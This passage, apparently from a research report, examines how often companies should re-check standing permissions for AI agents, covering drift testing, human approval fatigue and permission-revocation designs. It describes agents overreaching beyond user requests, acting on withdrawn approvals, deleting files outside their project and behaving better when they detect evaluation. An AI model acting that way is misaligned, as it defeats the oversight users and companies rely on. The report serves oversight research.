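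The test also needs a sound baseline. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) reports few false alarms and short delays when a cumulative-sum test tracked an AI's sensitivity to cancer. Results were much worse in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which looked for decline within long conversations. The decline started at the first turn, so there was no healthy period to use as a baseline. Even in a version that removed this background decline, a cumulative-sum test developed on one model caught only 6 of 18 drifting conversations on a second model and 1 of 18 on a third. A company would do better to measure the baseline on fresh copies of the agent when it grants the authorization, and again after any known change of model.

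### How much agents vary in practice

Overall scores are usually steadier than results on single tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same coding agent five times. The agent's overall score had a standard deviation of less than 1 point out of 100, but 16 of the 32 scenarios had a mix of passes and failures across the runs. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), agents' overall scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points between rounds, while an agent's result on a single task typically varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in its first run and 0.10 in its third. A re-check of a standing authorization usually concerns one job or one rule, so the single-task figures better indicate how noisy it is.

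*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that 42 percent of the agent configurations it tested finished their task in some runs but not in others. A company has to decide beforehand how to count unfinished runs. If it leaves them out, an agent that starts to stall on difficult tasks could appear to break fewer rules.

Some newer agents are far more consistent. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 computer-use tasks, and the agent got the same score all five times on 48 of them. Noise therefore depends on the agent and the task, so a company can't take its noise figure from someone else's benchmark.

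Bjarnason's group made the largest set of repeated runs, 60,000, on a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. Over ten identical runs of the whole benchmark, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reliably reduce the variation.

The standard-error formula tends to overstate the noise when an agent repeats a fixed set of tasks. In these results, one agent solved 31.4 percent of the tasks on average, for which the formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points, but the standard deviation between runs was 1.0 point. The formula treats every task as equally hard for the agent, but the agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others, and those tasks add little noise between runs. The formula can also understate the uncertainty about work outside the test, because 50 runs of one task provide little information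 about the other tasks an agent might be given.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked three agents, each on two models, to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They made 52 identical runs with each of the six pairings of agent and model. Results varied more between runs of one pairing than between the averages of the six pairings. When the researchers compared two pairings on three runs each, the weaker one did better 28 to 44 percent of the time.

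They also checked whether the delivered programs obeyed the task's rules about data, which is closer to what a re-check of a grant would test. Ten of the 312 runs, or 3.2 percent, broke those rules. If all the runs had the same chance of a violation, the true rate could still be from about 2 to 6 percent. The ten included the seven highest-scoring runs, so a manager who judged the agents only by the quality of their work would have picked one that broke the rules.

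### How many runs to make

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to calculate the uncertainty in tests of language models. Bjarnason and colleagues later calculated that detecting a 2-point improvement on their agent benchmark takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Each run covers all 500 tasks, so an agent would make about 4,500 attempts in the first case and 18,000 in the second.

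Measuring rare violations also requires large tests. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calculates that a study needs about 4,000 independent replies from each version of a model to distinguish a rate of 0.4 percent from one of 0.9 percent with 80 percent reliability. Replies to reworded versions of one question are not independent, which multiplied the variance in Kaplan's data by up to three.

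Kaplan recommends starting with a *null test*, which measures an unchanged model twice. Any difference between the two results is noise. In 40 such comparisons on one set of questions, the results typically differed by about 3 points. A company could run this test on its own agent in a day and learn how large a change must be to deserve attention. By Kaplan's rule, the smallest change that a test will detect 80 percent of the time is 2.8 times the standard error of the comparison.

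Adding questions reduced the noise more than using a better judge did. Kaplan used a second AI as the judge to score replies, and its inconsistency accounted for only 2 to 16 percent of the noise. Most of the rest came from the models being tested. Extra questions don't remove differences between servers, however. The same model gave results up to about 3 points apart on different servers, so a company that moves its test to a new server may see a change unrelated to the agent.

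The agent's settings matter even more. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. When the models reasoned before answering, they did about equally well on questions that offered them more resources or influence than their task needed. With reasoning switched off, the first model gave the proper answer 30 percentage points less often. A re-check should therefore use the same settings the agent uses at work. If the company later turns reasoning down to save money, it should test the agent again, however large the first test was.

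### Where an agent differs from a patient

The medical signal-to-noise method assumes that measurements are scarce, but a company can copy an agent and test it thousands of times, using simulated tools so that no supplier receives the test emails. The number of runs is limited mostly by budget. With 5,000 runs, the standard error for a 2 percent violation rate is 0.2 percentage points, compared with 2 points for 50 runs. Each copy should include the agent's history and stored memory, since these may be the source of its drift.

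Long tasks can make repeated testing expensive, even on copies of an agent. *Optimal stopping*, a post by the UK AI Security Institute, presents a free tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough. On public benchmarks, it eliminated 57 to 97 percent of the planned runs. The tool requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1 percent of the time, because the purpose of the test may be to find one rare success. The same caution applies to rare violations, so the tool would probably save fewer runs when testing for them.

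An agent can also change suddenly, for example when it gets a new model, and the company may not know. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. A small daily test with a cumulative sum works well for sudden changes because it can catch them within days and rarely interrupts anyone between changes.

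Many copies of an agent can fail together, whereas one patient's relapse is usually unrelated to another's. That makes a bad model more dangerous, but also easier to detect. Suppose 100 agents use the same model and each makes 5 test runs a day. Five runs show almost nothing about one agent, but if the failure rate of all the agents rose from 2 to 10 percent, the 500 runs together would almost certainly show it the same day. Pooling doesn't work for a fault in a single agent, because if one agent's rate rises to 10 percent and the others stay at 2, the pooled rate rises only to 2.08 percent. A company would have to watch both the pooled rate and the separate rate of each agent whose mistakes could be serious.

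The last difference is the hardest to correct for. Being measured can raise a patient's blood pressure, but an agent that recognizes a test may behave better than it does at work. More runs don't help, because they only estimate its test behavior more precisely.

Models can often tell when they are being tested, but it is less clear whether they act on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models examined distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers strengthened or weakened a model's awareness of being tested. Some found changes in behavior, in different directions for different models, while another found small effects at most. Kaplan's questions looked very much like tests, but the ones that looked most like tests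 showed no less drift than the others. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report, suggests that a newer model's better behavior may partly reflect greater awareness of being evaluated.

If an agent recognized tests equally often in every re-check, the bias would be about the same each time, and a company could still compare results over time. An upgrade can break that comparison, because a new model that is better at spotting tests could commit fewer violations in the re-check and just as many at work. The company could guard against this by also scoring a random sample of the agent's ordinary work against the same rules. The agent would have no test to recognize, though the scores would be noisier because real tasks differ from week to week.

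## User studies of permission requests from agents

Researchers can test the people who check an agent much as they test the agent itself. They mix requests that a careful person would refuse with ordinary ones. The share of the requests that should be refused that the person stops is the sensitivity of the human re-check. If sensitivity falls as the number of requests grows, people may have *approval fatigue*, the tendency to approve without reading after many requests.

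Most of these studies concern permission for a single action, not reviews of a standing authorization. The two overlap when a user answers "don't ask again", which turns a single request into a standing authorization.

### How many dangerous requests people stop

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent. Like removal rates in access reviews, these figures don't show how carefully people read the prompts, because most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Users do reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, though they may do so only because they want the work done differently.

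To measure sensitivity, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it.

Anthropic's auto mode, in which a language model judges actions before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0 percent). The testers caught only 6 that the model missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught to 89.6 percent.

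The testers caught a smaller share of dangerous commands than the 20 percent assumed for careless daily reviews in the inspection model. They had nothing of their own at risk, and people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also published the result as part of its case for making auto mode the default. But even people who caught three times as many dangerous commands as these testers would miss more than half of them.

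Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and flagged sessions are not typical.

The testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If the command tended to come later for testers who clicked through prompts quickly, differences between testers would explain part of the drop. Time spent working may also contribute, since a tester who has answered 50 prompts has usually worked longer than one who has answered 5.

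The drop also depends on the number of earlier prompts, which is different from their frequency. A manager who reviews one grant a month would take more than four years to reach 50 reviews, but a manager with 60 agents whose reviews all fall on the same morning could reach 50 by noon.

In a test of automated review, an earlier version of auto mode missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented, for example from their approval of a similar action earlier. Re-checking a standing authorization is supposed to catch this kind of mistake.

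### Approving each action or setting rules in advance

If people are poor at judging requests as they arrive, they might do better by deciding beforehand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, errands and an airport trip. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride the user had requested. The other 7 were *overreach*, actions outside what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

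In the first of three designs, 34 people approved or denied every action. In the second, a language model had already allowed 8 of the actions, and 44 people decided on the other 10, which included all 7 cases of overreach. In the third, 35 people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

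| | Approve each action | Automated review | Rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when the assistant asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

After adjustment for differences between actions and for their order, rules set in advance blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action (confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Including setup time, the rules saved about 13 seconds compared with approving each action, which could easily be due to chance.

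The rules gave little protection because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 people chose it for all four of their rules. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, a person had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

"Never" rules can also be too broad, and in this study they blocked 11 actions that the tasks required. But both actions that involved private information were overreach, so "never" would have stopped them without blocking anything the tasks required. Participants could not know this in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask".

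The approvals were not necessarily mistakes. Yan classed an action as overreach if the assigned tasks did not call for it, but a user may welcome an unrequested favor. The table shows how often people approved each action when the assistant asked.

| Action | Approve each action | Automated review | Rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
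| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Most people approved of the assistant calling the airport. Excluding that action, the overall approval rates are 32, 40 and 61 percent, so people still approved much of the more intrusive overreach.

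Participants had also said beforehand what they would want in similar situations. In the group with rules, 56 of the overreach requests were for something the same person had said the assistant should never do, and participants approved 24 of these. Some may have had good reasons to change their minds, but a "never" rule would have enforced their first answer.

### Why fewer prompts did not help

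In Yan's study, people who set rules in advance saw 39 percent fewer prompts than those who approved each action, but they approved a larger share of the overreaching requests they saw. This counts against the simple form of a common argument for longer intervals, that people who receive fewer requests will read each one more carefully.

Yan warns that this comparison is not entirely fair. People in the rules group saw a request only if they had chosen "ask" for that kind of action. Those who had chosen "never" did not see it, so those who did were probably more inclined to approve. But across all overreach actions, including those that a rule allowed or blocked automatically, 60 percent ran in the rules group and 40 percent ran when people approved each action. If people would have answered prompts the way their rules did, this difference in who saw requests explains only about 6 of the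 26 points between the two approval rates.

It is cleaner to compare approving each action with automated review, because everyone in those two groups decided on all 7 overreach actions. People with automated review had 10 prompts instead of 18 and were told that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of. They still approved 46 percent of the overreach actions, compared with 40 percent in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that fewer prompts made people more careful.

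Even this comparison changes more than the number of prompts. People may relax if they think software has already screened out the worst requests. Eighteen prompts in about 11 minutes may also be too few to tire anyone, so the study provides little evidence about someone who answers hundreds in a week.

Yan could not determine why people with rules approved so much. They may have felt that they had already taken precautions, though they reported feeling no more in control than the other groups. People in all three groups felt highly in control, so a company cannot judge whether a re-check works by how confident its reviewers feel.

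Decisions in the experiment had no real consequences, and 19 of the 35 people in the rules group joined after random assignment had ended. The main result still held among the 94 people who were randomly assigned, with rules blocking 25 points less overreach than approving each action did.

### Asking again only when an action crosses a boundary

A system could also try to choose better which actions to ask about. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. A language model describes each action by where its data comes from, where the data goes, how sensitive the data is, and what the action does, such as reading or writing. ConLeash lets the action run if it stays within what the user has already approved in all four respects, and otherwise asks the user again.

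The user can then choose how much to allow, such as searching one file or the whole folder, and ConLeash saves that choice as a standing permission. The user can also set absolute rules, such as never sending files from outside a project to external recipients.

With ConLeash, an event triggers the re-check. If the manager had let the office-move assistant email files from the move folder to suppliers, ConLeash should ask again before the assistant attaches a price list from the accounts system. Like other automated checks, it would not detect that the move was over, and its rules cannot set a time limit such as "allow for today".

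On a benchmark of 984 simulated sequences of actions, ConLeash made the right decision at 98.2 percent of steps. It allowed 98.3 percent of harmless actions without asking and caught 99.4 percent of those it should have questioned or blocked. But Li and colleagues produced the correct answers by simulating ConLeash's own decision procedure, so the benchmark measures how consistently the program applies its definition of a boundary, which may differ from users' definitions. The language model also took 4.7 seconds to describe each action, though preparing some descriptions in advance could reduce the delay.

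Li and colleagues replayed 50 real sessions from six developers. By their definition, 291 of the 1,435 actions crossed a boundary, and ConLeash detected 278 of them (95.5 percent). An "always allow" permission detected none. Claude Code's auto mode stopped only 6, because it checks whether an action is dangerous in itself, not whether it goes beyond what the user approved earlier. In one session, an agent that had been working in one project deleted a folder in another. Auto mode allowed the deletion, but ConLeash flagged it. Many other crossings may have been harmless, though, and asking the user about all 278 would add more than five questions per session.

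In the user study, 16 people each did three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary prompts that offered "allow", "deny" or "always allow". Four of the six tasks included overreach. People chose "always allow" in 46.3 percent of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3 percent with ordinary prompts. In ConLeash, that permission applied only within a boundary, while an ordinary "always allow" covered everything the tool could do. Earlier approvals covered 41.9 percent of actions, so people did not have to approve those again.

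Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference. The participants came from departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn, so they were not a random sample of users. One of the researchers also moderated every session by video call, which may have encouraged favorable answers. In a random sample, the same result would suggest that at least 70 percent of all users would prefer ConLeash.

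The study is small, but a bigger problem is that Li and colleagues report how often people granted permissions and not how often they refused an action that crossed a boundary. Asking at the right moment prevents harm only if people then refuse, and Yan's participants often agreed.

### How users avoid the prompts

In a 2026 review that Yan cites, Michael and Roesner examined 21 proposed permission systems and 5 commercial agents. They found that users often have to choose between approving actions repeatedly and relying on automated decisions that are hard to inspect.

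Users can avoid repeated permission requests by granting broad standing permissions. According to Anthropic, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any code. About 62 percent of users had either turned prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off. This fits Surapani and colleagues' warning that too many requests lead people to grant broad permissions, but users may also write such rules because they trust the agent.

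Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence of whether people are catching overreach. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

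For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them, and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher, because respondents were judging their own behavior.

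The interviews suggest several reasons why people pay less attention to permission requests. One person stopped paying attention because the requests all looked similar. Another complained of having to click something every 10 seconds. A third stopped reading when work was due in three hours. Asking less often would help the second person, but might not help someone rushing to meet a deadline. People also said they were more careful when more was at stake, and 76.6 percent looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

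These findings make it risky to treat past approvals as a guide to what users want. Yan suggests that if someone repeatedly approves messages to the same recipient, the software could propose a standing rule for that recipient. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or time pressure. A system that learned from them could permanently grant permissions that the user had approved carelessly. Yan would have the user confirm each new rule, but a tired user may accept that extra prompt without reading it.

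User attention is only part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, including security flaws that had not yet caused any known harm. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, in 31 the prompt did not give enough information, and some cases involved both. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains, so even a fully attentive user could miss the danger.

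The 80 cases do not show whether automatic approval makes damage more likely. They make up 28 percent of the reports, and a quarter of Claude Code sessions start with prompts turned off, but the two figures cover different products and periods. A fair comparison would require data on how much work agents did with and without automatic approval. People also had little reason to write about damage they prevented by refusing a request, so public reports leave out most of it.

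### An experiment that varies only frequency

These studies show that people often approve overreach by agents. The idea that frequent requests cause this is an inference. People may also approve because the prompt is unclear, they trust the agent, or they don't mind the extra action. If the cause is fatigue from frequent requests, a company should ask less often, but if the cause is unclear prompts, asking less often would only remove chances to catch a problem.

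An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to two groups that supervise the same agent for an hour. One group would decide on 60 actions. The other would decide on 10 of them, picked at random, and the rest would run without a prompt. Telling people that software had screened the requests was one complication in Yan's study, so this experiment would leave that out. Overreach would make up the same share of requests in both groups, because people may stop looking for problems they rarely see.

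Near the end of the hour, everyone would receive the same dangerous request, with the same wording and at the same minute. The researchers would compare how many people in each group refused it. They would need about 105 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop as large as the one in Anthropic's test, from 17 to 5 percent. A third group could answer the 60 requests over a week, to show whether the effect depends on the number of requests or on how close together they come.

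A test of scheduled reviews would take months. A company could adapt the trial suggested for access reviews, which uses deliberately outdated grants, by planting the same share of these grants in each group and disabling the access they appear to give. It should randomly assign review intervals to managers rather than to individual grants, because a manager worn out by weekly reviews of one agent may be less careful in the monthly review of another.

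## How deployed systems and rules set the interval today

Companies already run agents, so someone has had to choose re-check intervals without the results of such an experiment. For most users, the interval is how long the product lets an approval last.

### How long an approval lasts in Claude Code and Codex

The table compares approvals in Claude Code with those in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It draws on Anthropic's *permission modes* and list of approval types, and on OpenAI's *Rules*.

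| Product | What the user approves | How long the approval lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | An action whose prompt has no "don't ask again" option | One action |
| Claude Code | A blocked action that the user allows in conversation | One action, unless the user makes the approval standing |
| Claude Code | Changes to files | Until the session ends |
| Claude Code | A shell command, with "don't ask again" | Permanently, in one code repository |
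| Codex | A command that the user adds to the allow list | All of the user's future runs |

Neither product gives a saved command an end date, and the Codex rule format has no field for one. A Codex rule can include a written reason and examples of commands that it should and shouldn't match. Codex tests those examples each time it loads the rule, which shows whether the rule matches the right commands but not whether anyone still wants the rule.

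Anthropic says Claude Code offers to save a rule only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow. But if the user approves several commands joined together, one click can save up to five permanent rules.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a narrow saved rule usually takes effect before the reviewing model sees the action, so a test command permitted in March would still skip review in August. Claude Code suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, when a session enters auto mode. It restores them when the session leaves auto mode, without requiring the user to confirm that they still apply.

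Limits that a user states in conversation last longer than approvals. A limit such as "don't push" applies until the user lifts it, and Claude can't lift it by deciding that some condition has been met. But the reviewing model reads the limit from the conversation each time, so compacting the conversation can remove it. If the limit has to hold, Anthropic recommends saving a rule that blocks the action.

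Auto mode also has an event trigger. After 3 blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Codex sends approval requests to the user by default, but OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes an option to send them to a reviewer agent instead. Codex runs in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network, and the reviewer sees only requests that would already have needed approval. If too many routine requests need review, OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises adding narrow permissions for specific folders and commands. It warns that a broad rule, such as one for every command that starts with "python", can erase the boundary the reviewer is there to protect. Adding standing permissions reduces the number of re-checks, but the company then has to keep those permissions up to date.

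### Review schedules for companies

Cloud providers give advice on reviewing whole groups of agents. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* recommends that software alert the security team as soon as an agent's permissions change, and that the company review automated findings, such as unused permissions, every week. It also recommends formal reviews by people, more often for agents that can change important data than for agents that only look up information.

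AWS doesn't specify how often to hold the formal review, but it lists yearly reviews and a single schedule for all agents as common mistakes. AWS has a commercial interest in this advice because nearly every step uses one of its products.

The weekly check could have flagged the office-move permission, which nobody used between May and August. But an unused permission may still be necessary, and AWS leaves the decision about whether it is to the human review. Once the assistant started emailing suppliers again in August, an analysis of unused permissions would not have flagged it.

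Older rules for computer accounts do contain fixed intervals. PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle card payments, requires a review of user accounts at least every six months in version 4.0.1. For the accounts that software uses, the company sets the frequency through its own risk analysis. FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for the US government, sets intervals according to how much damage a breach could do. Its Revision 5 rules call for these reviews:

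| Type of service | Accounts with special privileges | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate impact | Every three months | Every year |
| High impact | Every month | Every six months |

FedRAMP specifies how often to re-check authorizations, which NIST's general catalog of security controls leaves to each organization. NIST's February 2026 draft on agents doesn't propose an interval either.

Under FedRAMP, privileged accounts on a moderate-impact service get four times as many reviews as other accounts. If reviews cost the same and accounts go bad equally often, the inspection formula justifies that ratio when a bad privileged account does 16 times as much harm per day as another bad account. Nothing in the rules suggests that anyone chose the intervals this way.

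These account rules cover some agents but not others. An agent with its own account would fall under the rules for software accounts, although those rules were written for ordinary programs. An agent that uses an employee's login would come up only when that employee's account is reviewed. A "don't ask again" rule on a developer's laptop isn't an account, so an account review could miss it.

### Approvals that outlive a change

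A long-lasting approval is safer if the product detects when the facts behind it change. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other 5, the product still acted on the approval after something relevant had changed. For example, OpenClaw would run a user-approved script even if someone had since rewritten it, and would carry out a queued action even after the owner had tightened the policy.

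The collection shows that such flaws occur in real products, but not how often they occur or how many remain undiscovered. Scheduled reviews would have been a poor remedy for these five flaws, because the change could come moments after a review.

Agents can't be relied on to notice a withdrawn approval. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks on simulated business services and told them to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The table shows, for four of the models, how many of 36 runs ended with an unauthorized change.

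| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Tool for looking up the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

The first column partly reflects the design of the test, since the agent had no way to discover the change in 22 of the 36 runs. The third column better reflects the agents' own behavior. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the status after the change in 34 runs, while Sonnet did so in 12. The fifth model, Claude Fable 5, behaved like Sonnet in the runs its provider didn't refuse.

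A company that withdraws a permission should therefore tell the agent as well as update the record. Even then, Qwen often sent its request before the notice could arrive. When the service checked the approval as it made each change, no unauthorized change went through, whatever the agent tried. The service and the scorer used the same rule, so the design guaranteed this result.

### A permission that ends with its subtask

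A permission can end when the work that needed it ends, instead of being re-checked on a schedule. Codex's cloud version, for example, makes passwords and other secrets available while it sets up a project, then removes them before the agent starts work.

PORTICO, the program that Santos-Grueiro presented in *Lingering Authority* in June 2026, applies the idea to smaller steps. In its main example, a coding agent has to pass a new timeout setting from one file to a second file. A contract written beforehand lists what the agent can use from the start (the first file and its test), what it may ask for (the second file), and what it may never touch (some notes on packaging). The run then goes as follows:

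1. The agent tries to read the packaging notes, and PORTICO refuses.
2. The agent asks for the second file, and PORTICO issues a temporary permission.
3. The agent reads and edits the file.
4. The tests pass, and PORTICO cancels the permission.
5. The agent tries to use the old permission again, and PORTICO refuses.

The agent can still see the file's name in its history at step 5, but the name no longer gives it access. Only a trusted event, such as a test that PORTICO ran itself or a decision by a person, can cancel or renew the permission. If the agent writes that it has finished, the permission stays the same.

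Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never cancelled them. After the subtask ended, PORTICO refused all 10 attempts to reuse a permission, while the other version allowed all 10. The result confirms that the mechanism works, but because the attempts were part of the test, it doesn't show how often agents misuse leftover permissions in ordinary work.

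In a separate set of 42 runs on real software projects, PORTICO completed 31 tasks, while the version without cancellation completed all 42. PORTICO fell short because some permissions ended too early, some contracts provided no way to renew them, and some agents didn't ask for a new permission. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long the contracts took to write.

Software tests give coding work an unusually clear finishing point. An office move has no such test, so somebody would have to record that it was over.

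### A version number for authority

Shajari's design handles changes that occur during the work. A chain of steps, starting with the evidence for trusting the agent, changes the version number that cancels an outdated trading order.

Suppose tests have shown that the agent trades well in calm markets, so the owner's policy lets it trade unsupervised up to a high limit. This authorization is version 41. The agent queues an order, and then prices begin to swing wildly. The test results are still genuine, but they don't apply to the new conditions, so they no longer show that the agent is safe to leave unsupervised. Under the same policy, the system lowers the agent's limit and updates the authorization to version 42. Just before the order goes out, the system compares the version it was queued under with the current one and stops the order because they differ.

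If the market calms down and the system restores the old limit, the number goes up again, to 43. The old order is still invalid and needs a new authorization.

The number changes only when the agent's authority changes. If it went up after every piece of market news, the system would keep cancelling orders that were still acceptable. A second, optional number covers facts that matter to one action, such as an approval for a particular trade.

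A version check can also fail if it combines parts of different approvals. In an example from *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, a manager approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and the manager approves a change to that version but later withdraws the approval. A program could check separately whether any approval is still in force (the first is) and whether any approval matches version 8 (the second does). It would then allow the change, though no approval still in force covers it. Santos-Grueiro's remedy is to require one approval to pass every test, which added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

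Shajari tested the design only in trading, with a simulated broker, and did not test what happens if authority changes at the moment a trade goes through. The design also depends on something detecting the price swings.

### Revocation that reaches delegated and queued work

Withdrawing a permission can fail to stop work that the agent has already passed on. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, September 2026) describes a worker agent shared by two owners, A and B. Acting for A, the worker puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside service. A then cancels the task, withdraws the access token and sees the local program stop. All three suggest that the work is over, but another machine can still pick up the message and complete the reservation.

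When A and B share a worker, shutting it down would stop B's work too. Zhu and Wang's protocol instead withdraws A's authority in stages. A central record first retires A's current authorization, so nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each outside service then sets up a barrier that rejects anything relying on the old authorization, and reports what it accepted before setting it up. The protocol also accounts for messages still travelling between services. The shared worker can continue a job only if B's authorization is enough by itself, and the record must show the switch from A to B.

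The result is "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate". If a service can't report whether it still has unfinished work, the result is "indeterminate", however long A waits.

Zhu and Wang ran 17 test cases on local software. In both cases where the owner only cancelled the task, the late action still went through. It also went through when the central record had retired the authorization but the service had no barrier. A barrier stopped it in all four cases that tested one, including after a restart. The tests used no real outside services, so they don't show how many such services could supply the necessary reports.

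The delay between finding a bad grant and stopping its work affects the value of re-checking. If a reviewer finds a bad grant on Monday but its queued work keeps running until Thursday, the harm lasts three days longer than the inspection formula assumes, and checking more often would not shorten that delay.

### Authority that an agent earns and can lose

Some industry frameworks give an agent more freedom after it has performed well. Zhang and Zhang object that good performance doesn't show that the agent can resist an attack or that a new tool is as safe as the old one. The agent may also have produced the evidence itself, for example by running the tests it passed.

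They would let an agent earn authority only below a ceiling that the user sets at the start. At any time, the agent's active authority is:

active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling

The symbol ∩ means that the agent gets only what appears in both sets. Suppose the ceiling for a coding agent covers editing files, running tests and pushing changes to one branch, and the agent begins with the first two. After a good result from an outside evaluator, the system proposes to add pushing and deployment to customers. The agent gains the right to push but not to deploy, because deployment is above the ceiling and no test result can raise the ceiling.

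The system can reduce an agent's authority at any time without evidence. Switching to a new model is a reason to measure the agent again, and the agent has to re-earn its authority after such a change, whatever the date. If the grant didn't list that kind of change as acceptable, the system suspends the grant until the user issues a new one.

Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent can't exceed the ceiling if an outside monitor sees every protected action and correctly bounds its effects. They acknowledge that the ceiling is hard to choose because a high one protects little and a low one interrupts useful work. If the agent can produce its own evidence, the ceiling is the only firm guarantee, so a company should set it as though the agent already had everything below it.

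*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) points out that when an agent copies itself and every successor receives a fresh copy of the original grant, the total authority multiplies. If an agent with a $1,000 budget splits into three, the copies could spend $3,000 between them even if each passes its own re-check, so the company would have to check the total as well.

### Whether to have standing permissions at all

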